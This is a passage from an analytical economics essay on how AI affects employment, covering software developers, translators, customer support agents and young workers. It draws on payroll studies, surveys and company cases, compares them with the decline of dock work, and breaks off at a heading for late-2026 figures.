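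Pave, a company that sells pay data, credits the Jevons paradox with a rise in engineers' share of new hires at its clients, from 19.3 per cent in late 2023 to 22.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 (*Are Software Engineers Being Replaced by AI?*, 2026). But engineers' share can rise even when companies hire fewer of them, if other hiring falls further. At 12 large technology companies, engineering hiring was 11 per cent below its 2019 level and total hiring was 25 per cent below, according to data from the investment firm SignalFire reported by Northeastern University. Those two falls would raise engineers' share of hires by 19 per cent, about the same proportional rise as in Pave's data. Young startups, however, hired 7 per cent more engineers in 2025 than in 2019.

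### Beginners and the hiring freeze

Most of the new demand has been for experienced developers. Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase in vacancies that Indeed recorded in the year to May 2026. Research by the Burning Glass Institute and the charity Girls Who Code found that vacancies for beginners fell by 27 per cent in four years while senior developers' pay jumped (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*). The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, more than two and a half times the median for all workers. At SignalFire's 12 large companies, entry-level hiring was down by about 65 per cent from 2019.

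Payroll records show the same split. *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025. About 7.1 per cent of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering were unemployed, according to an Associated Press analysis, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). That rate is partly due to the large number of students who chose computing during the boom.

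AI cannot have started the fall in hiring. Developer vacancies on Indeed peaked in early 2022, the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and ChatGPT came out in November, when AI models could still do little of a developer's work. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, lists higher interest rates, over-hiring in the pandemic and remote work as other possible causes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* argues that over-hiring was a cause, since companies that recruited heavily in the boom already had the people they needed. Crane and Soto's method removes the effect of a slump that hits a whole industry, but it would not remove the effect of a correction by firms across industries that had hired too many coders in particular.

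*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that interest rates affect hiring in general but do not explain well why beginners lost so much more than others. That is a good argument about vacancies and hiring, but a weaker one about the number of young developers in work. A firm that stops recruiting for any reason soon has fewer staff aged 22 to 25, because those it has grow older and nobody replaces them. The dock workforce shrank in much the same way, with registered men protected and newcomers kept out. AI may well be prolonging a hiring freeze that interest rates and over-hiring began. The best evidence for this is that beginners' vacancies stayed weak after senior hiring recovered.

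### Two readings of the same numbers

An optimist can say that developers have had better tools for decades, from cloud computing to shared open-source code, and that output has grown faster than productivity throughout. Output per developer rose 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, and there are more developers than ever. The recent recovery in vacancies began when coding agents arrived, the opposite of what we would expect if agents were replacing developers en masse. And because people still do part of the work, demand needs to grow only modestly to make up for the jobs lost.

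A sceptic can answer that all of those gains came from tools that developers had to operate. Bessen accepts that software jobs could decline as cloth jobs did if people stopped wanting new products, or if firms could make software with no human labour. New apps already struggle to find users, and AI is taking over reviewing code as well as writing it. A required multiplier of 1.47 can rise to 2.3 or more within a few model generations, much faster than demand has ever grown.

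So far the evidence favours the optimists for developers as a whole, and the sceptics for programmers and beginners. Neither side can show that cheaper code caused the growth in demand, because nobody has a good price series for custom software or a count of the programs that firms write for themselves. The employment figures count people rather than hours, so they would miss a change like the one at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the share of activity outside normal working hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent. The payroll data also don't follow graduates who never got a first job in software, who are the closest equivalent to the boy who left school in Poplar after the docks had stopped recruiting.

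## Translation and customer support: work that AI can do nearly whole

Software developers still have plenty to do after AI writes the code, so demand needs to grow only modestly to keep them employed. Translators and customer support agents have less left to do. A translation system can produce a finished text, and a support system can answer a customer and close the case, much as a container crane could load a ship with hardly anyone on the quay.

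When machines finish part of the output alone, the arithmetic of an offset needs one more term:

labour after ÷ labour before = demand multiplier × people's share ÷ productivity multiplier

People's share is the fraction of the output that a person still works on, and the productivity multiplier applies only to that fraction. At the first container terminals the share was one, because dockworkers handled every box. If software answers two-thirds of customer queries, the number of queries has to triple to keep the agents' hours constant, even if the agents work no faster. If it answers nine-tenths, the number has to rise tenfold. Demand for a product can therefore grow severalfold while demand for the human labour in it shrinks.

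### A hundred billion words a day

Google launched its free Translate service in 2006 and released it as a phone app in 2010. By 2016 it reported translating more than 100 billion words a day. In China, 6.87 million people do translation work, according to the country's 2026 industry report. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Has AI taken translators' rice bowl?"; Fan, 2026) quotes that figure from a talk by Peng Tianyang, the head of a translation school in Beijing. If each of them translated 2,500 words a day, a normal professional output, they would produce about 17 billion words a day, about a sixth of what Google handled in 2016.

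Most of that volume was probably new. A tourist who photographs a menu would never have hired a translator, and neither would most people selling second-hand goods. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by about 11 per cent after eBay began translating its listings by machine. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*, expects small firms in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka to win foreign customers in the same way, because language barriers restrict trade about as much as tariffs do. This extra translation benefits exporters and their customers but gives translators no work.

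Sales of language services and related AI fell 2.7 per cent in 2025, to $30.85 billion, according to Slator, a research company that follows the language industry. Sales at traditional language companies fell 5.1 per cent, while those at technology platforms grew by nearly 20 per cent. If those two groups made up the whole market, the platforms had about a tenth of it.

Revenue is price times quantity, so falling prices should raise revenue if the elasticity of demand is above one. A fall in both prices and revenue points to an elasticity below one. One year's figure is not proof, because other things, such as a weak economy, may also have cut revenue.

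The output of China's translation industry also fell in 2025. Peng warned against too much pessimism, because the official statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Including those companies might show that the industry is still growing, but it would not mean more work for translators.

### From writing to correcting

Agencies used to pay freelancers to write a text in another language. Many now run the text through a machine first and pay the freelancer to check and correct the result, which they call post-editing. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes how agencies cut their rates when they made this change. Four Chinese translators told a similar story to the online publication Sina Fengniao, whose article *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("The narrow road for young translators") also ran on the business site Huxiu. The last column shows how much faster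 a translator would have to work to earn as much per hour as before:

| Work | Earlier rate | Later rate | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech subtitles, per minute of video | $5 | $1.50 | 3.3 times |
| Legal, financial and academic texts, per word | – | About half | 2 times |
| Written translation in China, per 1,000 characters | 350–500 yuan | 150–200 yuan | About 2.4 times |

These rates come from individual translators, and the Chinese row exaggerates the fall because it compares one company's high-end price in 2017 with the ordinary price now. But few of the people interviewed thought post-editing was nearly fast enough to make up for the lower rates. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that a thorough check means reading both texts at once, and that this is two or three times harder than translating, for half the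 pay.

Many experienced translators refuse post-editing, the work of correcting machine translations, and less skilled people take their place. Some companies no longer pay anyone to check the output. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a splitting market, in which cheap work is under threat but clients at the top still look for excellent translators.

By Fan's figures, machines in China now complete nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks alone, and people post-edit about 40 per cent. If the remaining 30 per cent takes as long as ever and post-editing takes half as long as translating, a given volume needs roughly 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or half the earlier labour. Volume would then have to double to keep translators' hours constant. If post-editing took only 30 per cent as long, as the new subtitle rate implies, volume would have to grow to 2.4 times its earlier level.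 Both increases are smaller than the 17.6-fold increase the docks needed, but the paid market is shrinking.

The Financial Times contrasts translation with software development, where AI took over the typing and left developers the problem-solving. In translation, AI took over the part that needed the most thought and left people the checking. Imas's point about jobs with few tasks also applies, since an agency that automates the translating has automated most of the work it was paying for.

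### How many translators are left?

The most careful study of jobs, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey (2025), compared 695 local labour markets in the United States by how much people used Google Translate after the app came out in 2010. It judged use by local interest in the service. Employment of translators and interpreters did worse where people used the app more. Frey estimates the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023. Slator gives the official 2023 count as 78,300, so by Frey's estimate there would have been over a third more jobs without machine translation.

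A city with many immigrants may both search more for Google Translate and employ more interpreters, so use of the app is not random. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in use that come from an outside cause, and ran placebo tests to check that their method did not find effects where there should be none. The results held up. But comparing places may miss some of the damage, because a translator in Denver can lose a client in Boston. The study period also ends only a year after ChatGPT appeared, so the 28,000 mostly reflects older and much weaker systems.

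The two economists also examined millions of job advertisements. Demand fell for all five languages they studied (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German), though less in computing and engineering. So some of the loss affected people who were not translators, such as bilingual staff in sales or health care.

A shortfall of 28,000 does not mean that the number of translators fell. Slator reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 68,200 in 2016 and forecast 80,300 by 2026. By 2023 the number had risen most of the way to that forecast. Michigan Public reported in June 2024 that the "great AI massacre of translator jobs" had not arrived. Another series, in Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, shows 82,682 in 2024, almost the same as the year before, but its margin of error is about 7,000. The Financial Times, using figures that exclude freelancers, found that translators'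 share of American employment had fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak.

All of these counts combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech. The British linguists' institute CIOL says in *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026) that AI is far from reliable enough for public-service interpreting, although it has improved faster than members expected in languages such as Arabic and Chinese. A steady total could therefore hide a fall in written translation offset by growth in hospital and court interpreting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the combined occupation to grow by 2 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with its forecast of 18 per cent for 2016–26.

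Freelancers have lost much more. *AI and Jobs* (2023) followed 2,276 workers on an online platform and compared translators with similar freelancers in construction design, a field ChatGPT had hardly affected. After ChatGPT's release, translators took on fewer translation jobs and earned 29.7 per cent less from them. The Financial Times reports that new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50 per cent in two years. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, puts the fall in online demand for skills such as writing and translation at 20 to 50 per cent. Some of these freelancers may have found clients elsewhere, which platform records would not show.

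Employed translators' pay has held up better. Their median pay was $60,170 in May 2025, about 30 per cent more than in 2016, while consumer prices rose by about a third. The Financial Times writes that translators now typically earn less than the average American worker, but Slator put their median pay in 2024 about 20 per cent above the median for all workers. Both can be true, because very high earners pull the average for all workers well above the median.

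Who is leaving the profession is less clear. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. Of the 197 who answered the question, 29.4 per cent were thinking of leaving because of AI and another 17.8 per cent were undecided. Only 18 per cent of members started the survey, and people who feel threatened had more reason to answer. Canada's federal Translation Bureau, a major employer of translators, plans to cut its workforce by a quarter by 2030.

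Newcomers are in the weakest position, as they were on the docks and are in software. Of 48 Quebec translators able to supervise a student placement, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing to do so. Translators told Sina Fengniao that beginners used to learn on cheap, simple texts, but clients now give those to machines and want experienced people for the rest.

### An assistant for support agents

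*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cited American forecasts that demand for translators would grow rapidly and that customer service jobs would decline by 2029 as companies automated them. The translator forecast now looks wrong, but the customer service forecast still looks reasonable.

Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an early AI tool for support work in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). A large software company gave its agents, most of them in the Philippines, an assistant that followed their chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. The company introduced it gradually from late 2020, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Among 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced and less skilled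 agents gained about 30 per cent. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. With the assistant, an agent two months into the job did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

A person still handled every chat, so people's share stayed at one, and 15 per cent more queries would have been enough to keep every agent busy. That study covered an older kind of tool, built on a language model from before ChatGPT. Companies have since bought systems that answer customers directly.

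### Closing the case without a person

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered and that it was hiring people again. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents. The company hired the new staff so that customers could always reach a person, and nothing it published suggests that they came close to doing as much work as it had automated.

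In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice system that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. The number of jobs was tiny for a large bank, but the case shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a company's call figures.

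Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents now handled much of the work. Salesforce sells those agents, so it had a commercial reason to stress the cut, and Benioff did not say how many of the 4,000 moved to other jobs in the company. He also said that over 26 years Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers because it lacked the staff, and that AI agents were now contacting them. This was a large unmet demand of the kind optimists point to, but AI agents met it instead of new employees.

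In October 2025 Gartner, a research company, asked 321 customer service managers how AI had affected their staffing. Only a fifth had cut jobs because of it, while 55 per cent reported steady staffing and more customers. In those companies, the extra customers were mostly handled by machines or by existing agents working faster. However, managers' survey answers are a weak measure of these changes.

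### Does cheaper support bring more questions?

Customers rarely pay for support, so making it cheaper to provide cannot attract them the way a cheaper shirt does. They do spend time waiting for it, and the company decides how much help to offer. Klarna's assistant worked around the clock in more than 35 languages, and its average conversation took under two minutes, compared with 11 before. A customer who once gave up after ten minutes on hold may now ask for help, which would raise the number of queries.

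Support is also a derived demand, because people contact a company only when a payment fails or they cannot work out how to use something. Better answers can reduce the need to ask, and Klarna reported 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries after it introduced the assistant. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger, because these companies publish the number of conversations that AI handles but almost never the total before and after. If queries doubled and software answered two-thirds of them, agents would still have a third less work, assuming the rest took as long as before. The loss would be smaller in practice, because the cases that reach a person are usually harder.

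### Call centres in three countries

The United States had about 3 million customer service representatives in 2019 and 2.8 million in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected a further fall of 5 per cent by 2034. Companies were moving call centres abroad and customers were moving to websites long before AI could hold a conversation, so the decline so far is weak evidence of AI's effect. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to study software developers also show that the number of customer service workers aged 22 to 25 fell after late 2022, while the number of older ones kept growing. That pattern is harder to attribute to offshoring alone.

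Hiring has slowed sharply at Indian firms that run call centres, payroll and data processing for other companies. Reuters reported in 2025, using figures from the staffing company TeamLease Digital, that these firms employed about 1.65 million people and had added fewer than 17,000 in each of the previous two years, compared with 130,000 in 2022–23. A fall in orders after the pandemic could explain part of the slowdown, and the total includes many people who never speak to a customer.

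Growth in Philippine outsourcing had not yet slowed. The country's outsourcing association reported 1.7 million workers and revenue of $35.5 billion in 2023, and 1.82 million workers and $38 billion in 2024. Both grew by about 7 per cent, so revenue per worker hardly changed, which we would not expect if AI were already doing a large part of the work. The association's members may have been winning contracts from more expensive countries while automating, and national totals cannot separate the two effects. In that case, Filipino agents could keep gaining jobs for a while even as the world's call centres need fewer people, just as dock work in Newark and Elizabeth grew for ten years before it fell.

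## The wider labour market: whether other work can absorb people

In 1967 about 80,000 of the roughly 74 million people working in the United States were dockworkers, or about one in a thousand. Over the next nineteen years the docks lost some 69,000 jobs by the national count, which probably exaggerates the loss, while total employment grew by about 35 million. The docks' loss equalled about two weeks of average job growth. The country could easily absorb that many people, although some places never recovered.

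AI affects far more occupations. Economists measure its reach by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI systems can do or speed up. Imas discusses the best-known estimate, published in 2023, which counts tasks that a language model could help a person do in half the time. About 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 per cent could have at least half affected. Nineteen per cent of today's workers is about 30 million people, several hundred times the number on the docks in 1967.

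A docker who left the port could drive a bus or build houses, jobs the container had not changed. A support agent who looks for work as a clerk or a translator will find that AI is changing those jobs too. Exposure to AI does not mean job loss, though, and some exposed workers will gain.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), who used records from the payroll company ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared the number of workers in each fifth with the number in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

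They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4 per cent. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has changed little.

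Growth in less exposed occupations made up for roughly two-thirds of the jobs young people lost in the most exposed ones. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57 per cent of the young workers in November 2022, so an 11 per cent fall there removed about 6.3 per cent of all young people's jobs. Less exposed occupations added back about 4.3 per cent. Young employment therefore fell by about 2 per cent, while employment grew in every older age group. The records count workers but don't track where they went, so the new jobs may not have gone to the people who missed out on the old ones.

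To see whether something other than AI explains the gap, the economists compared occupations that were alike in other ways. The table shows how much less young employment grew in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, in percentage points:

| Allowing for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
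| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and home working hardly changes the gap, but adjusting for education cuts it by half or more, and chance could explain what is left. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that textbooks and degrees teach. If so, it would do the most harm in graduate jobs, and adjusting for education would wrongly remove part of its effect. Alternatively, employers may have cut back on new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. The same gap appears in jobs that need no degree, which gives some support to the first explanation.

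The pattern of AI use also suggests that AI is a cause. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Anthropic's Claude model, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly work alongside it. But employment in exposed and unexposed jobs was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The ADP sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and it shows a bigger gap than national surveys do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that the difference from the surveys lies mostly in education, health care and public administration.

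### Danish workplaces that use chatbots and those that do not

The ADP records do not show which firms use AI, so Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, provide a useful addition because they asked workers directly. With Denmark's statistics office, they invited 115,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers, to answer a survey in late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how pay and hours had changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who did not. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not.

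The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. Young workers in exposed occupations were losing ground in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at others. This is good evidence that something other than AI started the decline.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, before companies had coding agents that could do much of a developer's work. Comparing workplaces also misses any effect that reaches all of them. For example, if an accounting firm that uses AI takes clients from one that doesn't, the second firm may stop hiring juniors. We can therefore learn little about 2026 from the Danish data, but they are a strong reason not to blame AI for every change in the labour market since ChatGPT's release.

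### How unusual is the gap?

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used American employers' records to make the same calculation for three periods. They measured how much young workers' employment in exposed industries had changed compared with other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44. On this measure, young workers' relative employment had fallen about 16 per cent by the end of 2025, compared with about 15 per cent in the recession of 2001 and its aftermath and about 18 per cent in the recession of 2008–09.

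A gap of this size can therefore occur without AI. But in the earlier recessions older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up. Meng and Chen's other source, a household survey that runs to September 2026, shows a gap of 12 per cent when calculated from national totals. The gap shrinks to 2 per cent when every combination of occupation, state and month counts equally, so the survey evidence is fragile.

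Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole workforce instead. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs it can do. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In its analysis of October 2026, the Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

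This does not contradict the ADP results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their shortfall in exposed jobs is only about 1 per cent of all employment in it, which would barely show in a measure of the whole workforce. The studies mostly agree that young people in exposed work have fallen behind and that the rest of the workforce has not. They disagree about how much of this AI caused, and the studies that identify which firms use AI do not settle the question. Meng and Chen point out that American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found slower junior hiring inside firms that adopted AI, the opposite of the Danish result.

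### A hiring freeze instead of a register

Dock employers shrank their workforces mainly by not replacing people who left, and employers in exposed occupations seem to be doing the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between the two groups comes from hiring rather than faster dismissal.

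Meng and Chen are more cautious, because the answer depends on who counts as a hire. Some totals count a person who starts and leaves within three months as both a new hire and a departure, while others leave that person out. The same net loss can therefore look more like weak hiring or more like fast turnover. Their data also cannot distinguish a hiring freeze from a failure to renew short contracts, which would hurt people already in the job. Dock registers were incomplete in a similar way, since they usually left out casual workers.

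As attrition reduced the dock workforce, British law and American union contracts protected the remaining registered men from dismissal. Most American office workers have no such protection, so a firm that has stopped hiring can still start dismissing people. Closing the registers turned away a few thousand young men a year, who could look for other manual work. By contrast, the occupations exposed to AI employed more than half of the young workers in the ADP sample.

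Ports could stop recruiting because they expected to need fewer dockers permanently, but firms that want experienced engineers and lawyers in ten years' time will need a supply of them. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to replace the lost entry-level jobs if experience remains valuable enough. They accept that some of this training would require novices to work unpaid or pay to take part.

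### New tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work published in 2018, described technology as a race between two processes. Machines take over tasks that people used to do, and the economy invents new tasks that people do better than machines. In the simplest version of their model, every task takes an equal share of spending, so the share of income that goes to workers equals the share of tasks that people still do. It follows that

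total pay after ÷ total pay before = (workers' share after ÷ workers' share before) × output multiplier

The test for a single job also applies to the whole economy. Workers receive roughly 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce. If AI took over a quarter of their tasks and no new tasks replaced those, their share would fall to 45 per cent, and output would have to rise by a third to keep total pay the same. At 2 per cent annual growth, that would take more than fourteen years. If new tasks brought the share back up to 50 per cent, output would have to rise by only a fifth.

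About 60 per cent of Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. Spread evenly over those 78 years, new specialities gained about 0.77 per cent of all workers each year. If AI removed a tenth of all jobs, new specialities growing at that pace would take about 13 years to employ as many people. The tenth is only an illustration, and older kinds of work can grow as well.

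Humlum and Vestergaard found that new tasks appeared quickly within existing jobs. About 17 per cent of chatbot users at Danish workplaces with active AI programmes said they had taken on new work, such as checking what the AI wrote, compared with about 8 per cent at workplaces without such programmes. These tasks keep people busy, but people may no longer be needed to check AI's output as it improves.

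New jobs also tend to go to different people from those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson observe that the factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. On the docks, too, most of the later jobs went to people other than the displaced dockworkers.

### Which part of the job goes

Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on whether machines take over the hardest or easiest parts of a job. Computers took over accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic. The remaining work needed more skill, so fewer people qualified for it. Between 1980 and 2018 the clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent and their number fell by 32 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the difficult tracking and pricing and left the counting and stacking. Their wages fell by 13 per cent and their number grew by 175 per cent.

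Autor and Thompson found that across 303 occupations, a large rise in the expertise a job required (one standard deviation) went with an 18 per cent rise in wages. They measured expertise by how specialised the words in a job's task descriptions were. Pacific coast dockworkers resemble the accounting clerks, since cranes replaced the lifting and the smaller workforce earned more, although the union's bargaining power explains much of the increase in pay. Translators resemble the inventory clerks in pay, but their numbers have not grown.

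New jobs can therefore match the number lost while pay falls. The theory fits young software developers less well. Autor and Thompson expected AI to lower junior engineers' wages and perhaps bring more people into the job, because AI takes over the basic programming that used to be their main skill. So far, payroll records show fewer young workers and steady base pay. Pay may adjust more slowly than hiring.

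### Jobs with many tasks and jobs with few

Imas starts from a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job is only as good as all its parts. The value of the work is the quality of each task multiplied together, as when a single failed seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Take again the job of five equal tasks, in which automating one gives the worker a quarter more time for each of the others. If the worker did every task to a quality of 1 before, the product changes from 1 to

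1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × machine's quality = 2.44 × machine's quality

The worker produces more as long as the machine does its task more than 0.41 times as well as the person did. That makes the worker more valuable and can raise the wage, but it does not guarantee the same number of jobs. If the machine is as good as the person was, each worker produces 2.44 times as much, and customers have to buy 2.44 times as much to keep everyone employed. Imas accepts that whether they would depends on how elastic demand is.

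Jobs with one main task get no such benefit. Imas thinks people should worry more about trucking and warehousing, which standard measures of exposure rank low. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, and many are in their fifties. Long-haul drivers mainly drive, while others load the goods and plan the route, so a self-driving truck would do nearly the whole job. Companies such as Aurora and Kodiak already run driverless trucks on limited routes. Warehouse work such as picking, packing and sorting is similarly narrow, and some warehouses abroad run around the clock with hardly any staff.

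These jobs probably grew with container traffic. If Imas is right, some of the work that could have absorbed people displaced from the docks is now at risk itself, so displaced office workers can't count on it. A reader of the essay argued that firms have little reason to automate the last task in a complicated job until the others are automated, so a worker could become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose the job.

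### Where the saved money goes

The best argument that other work can absorb people is about total spending, and does not need demand to grow for any particular product. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank close to the labour movement, argues that unemployment rises when people, firms and governments spend too little to buy everything the economy could produce. If a hotel has rooms and staff for 50 parties and only 45 come, some of the staff have nothing to do. Governments and central banks can raise spending, so they can keep unemployment low however fast productivity grows.

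The institute points to the five recessions before the pandemic, when growth in actual output fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points, while growth in what the economy could produce slowed by only 0.4. These recessions came from a collapse in spending, not from a burst of technology that made workers unnecessary. In the late 1990s productivity grew quickly as the internet spread, and unemployment was low. After the pandemic, government spending helped to bring unemployment down from 6.7 per cent in December 2020 to below 4 per cent a year later.

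All this happened when the economy's capacity grew slowly and predictably, and the institute's data end in 2023. If AI greatly raised capacity in a few years, governments would have to raise spending just as fast, and the extra money would have to go on things that people make. If AI produced most of what the money bought, total output could rise with few new jobs, just as customer support can grow without more agents.

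Albrecht asks what people buy with the money they save. Economists have estimated that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of the long shift in spending from farm goods to manufactures to services, and changing prices explain the rest. If that continues, people will spend more on restaurants, care and teaching as they get richer, rather than buying more of whatever AI makes cheap. In experiments, exclusivity also raised the value people placed on an artwork, by 44 per cent if a person had made it and 21 per cent if AI had. Albrecht adds that the industries that buy the most software pay 67 per cent of their income to workers, compared with 55 per cent in those that buy the least. That is weaker evidence, because industries with many highly paid staff have more reason to buy software.

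Farming is the largest example of other work absorbing displaced workers. It employed 80 to 90 per cent of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs less than 2 per cent now, while real income per worker has risen about 25-fold. AI Frontiers concludes that workers should hope AI is much better than they are at the tasks it takes over. A machine that is only slightly better than a person takes the job without making the product much cheaper, so customers have little extra money to spend elsewhere. This happened in the container's first decade, when dock hours fell but freight hardly got cheaper.

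But the farming transition took generations. In England, threshing machines destroyed farm labourers' winter work within a few years, and the labourers rioted in 1830. There were few riots in areas with other jobs nearby.

### If AI does the new work too

A container crane could not drive a truck or keep accounts, so people who left the docks did not have to compete with it in their next job. People who lose work to AI may have to compete with it in their next job too. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new task helps workers only if people do it better or more cheaply than machines. If AI can do it from the start, the task raises output but not pay. In an early example, Salesforce used AI agents rather than new employees to contact customers it had never had time to call back.

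Autor and Thompson explain why this could happen now. Programmers had to spell out the steps for earlier software, so it couldn't take over tasks that people do without being able to explain how. AI can learn those tasks from examples. In chess, teams of people and computers briefly played better than either alone, but then adding a person stopped helping. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

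The gains could also go to the owners of AI. Under Albrecht's deliberately extreme assumptions, workers would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all spending. At that minimum, by the formula above, output would have to reach about thirteen times today's level to keep their total pay the same. People might still live well if everything became cheap, but they would have little to bargain with. Autor and Thompson suggest giving every citizen shares in productive companies from birth, because a democracy in which most people depend on handouts from a few owners may not last.

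Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, think that firms are already keeping the gains from AI. They compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in those that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. Slok has also forecast that cheaper professional work would create jobs.

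Service workers had the largest fall, 24.3 per cent, while top earners showed no clear change. Low-paid workers had received unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, so a later slowdown may have little to do with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also saw little change in base pay. The evidence that employers are already taking AI's gains out of wages is weak.

### What sixteen economists expected

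The Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists how AI would affect the economy. One of them, Bharat Chandar, reports in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that all expected higher productivity but disagreed about jobs. Five forecast a net loss of jobs, eight no change and two net growth. The five were Acemoglu, Restrepo, Rebecca Henderson, Justin Wolfers and Chandar, who is also an author of the ADP study. All five expected AI to replace workers more than it helps them, and to reduce demand for white-collar jobs.

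The question did not define a net loss or set a date, so Chandar took it to mean a fall, over about 50 years, in the share of people aged about 25 to 54 who work or look for work. He expects that fall because people will be rich enough to choose not to work. Higher wages let people work less but also reward them for working more, while income from shares or government payments only lets them work less. Europe's landed aristocrats, who lived on rents, worked little. On this view, fewer jobs could be good news if most people own some of the capital or receive payments from those who do.

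Acemoglu's forecast probably has a different basis. Humlum and Vestergaard cite his estimate that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. AI Frontiers warned about technology that replaces people while making products only slightly cheaper. At the other extreme, Amodei has predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. The panel members are therefore answering different questions, so their answers can't be combined into a poll on job losses.

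### The figures for late 2026

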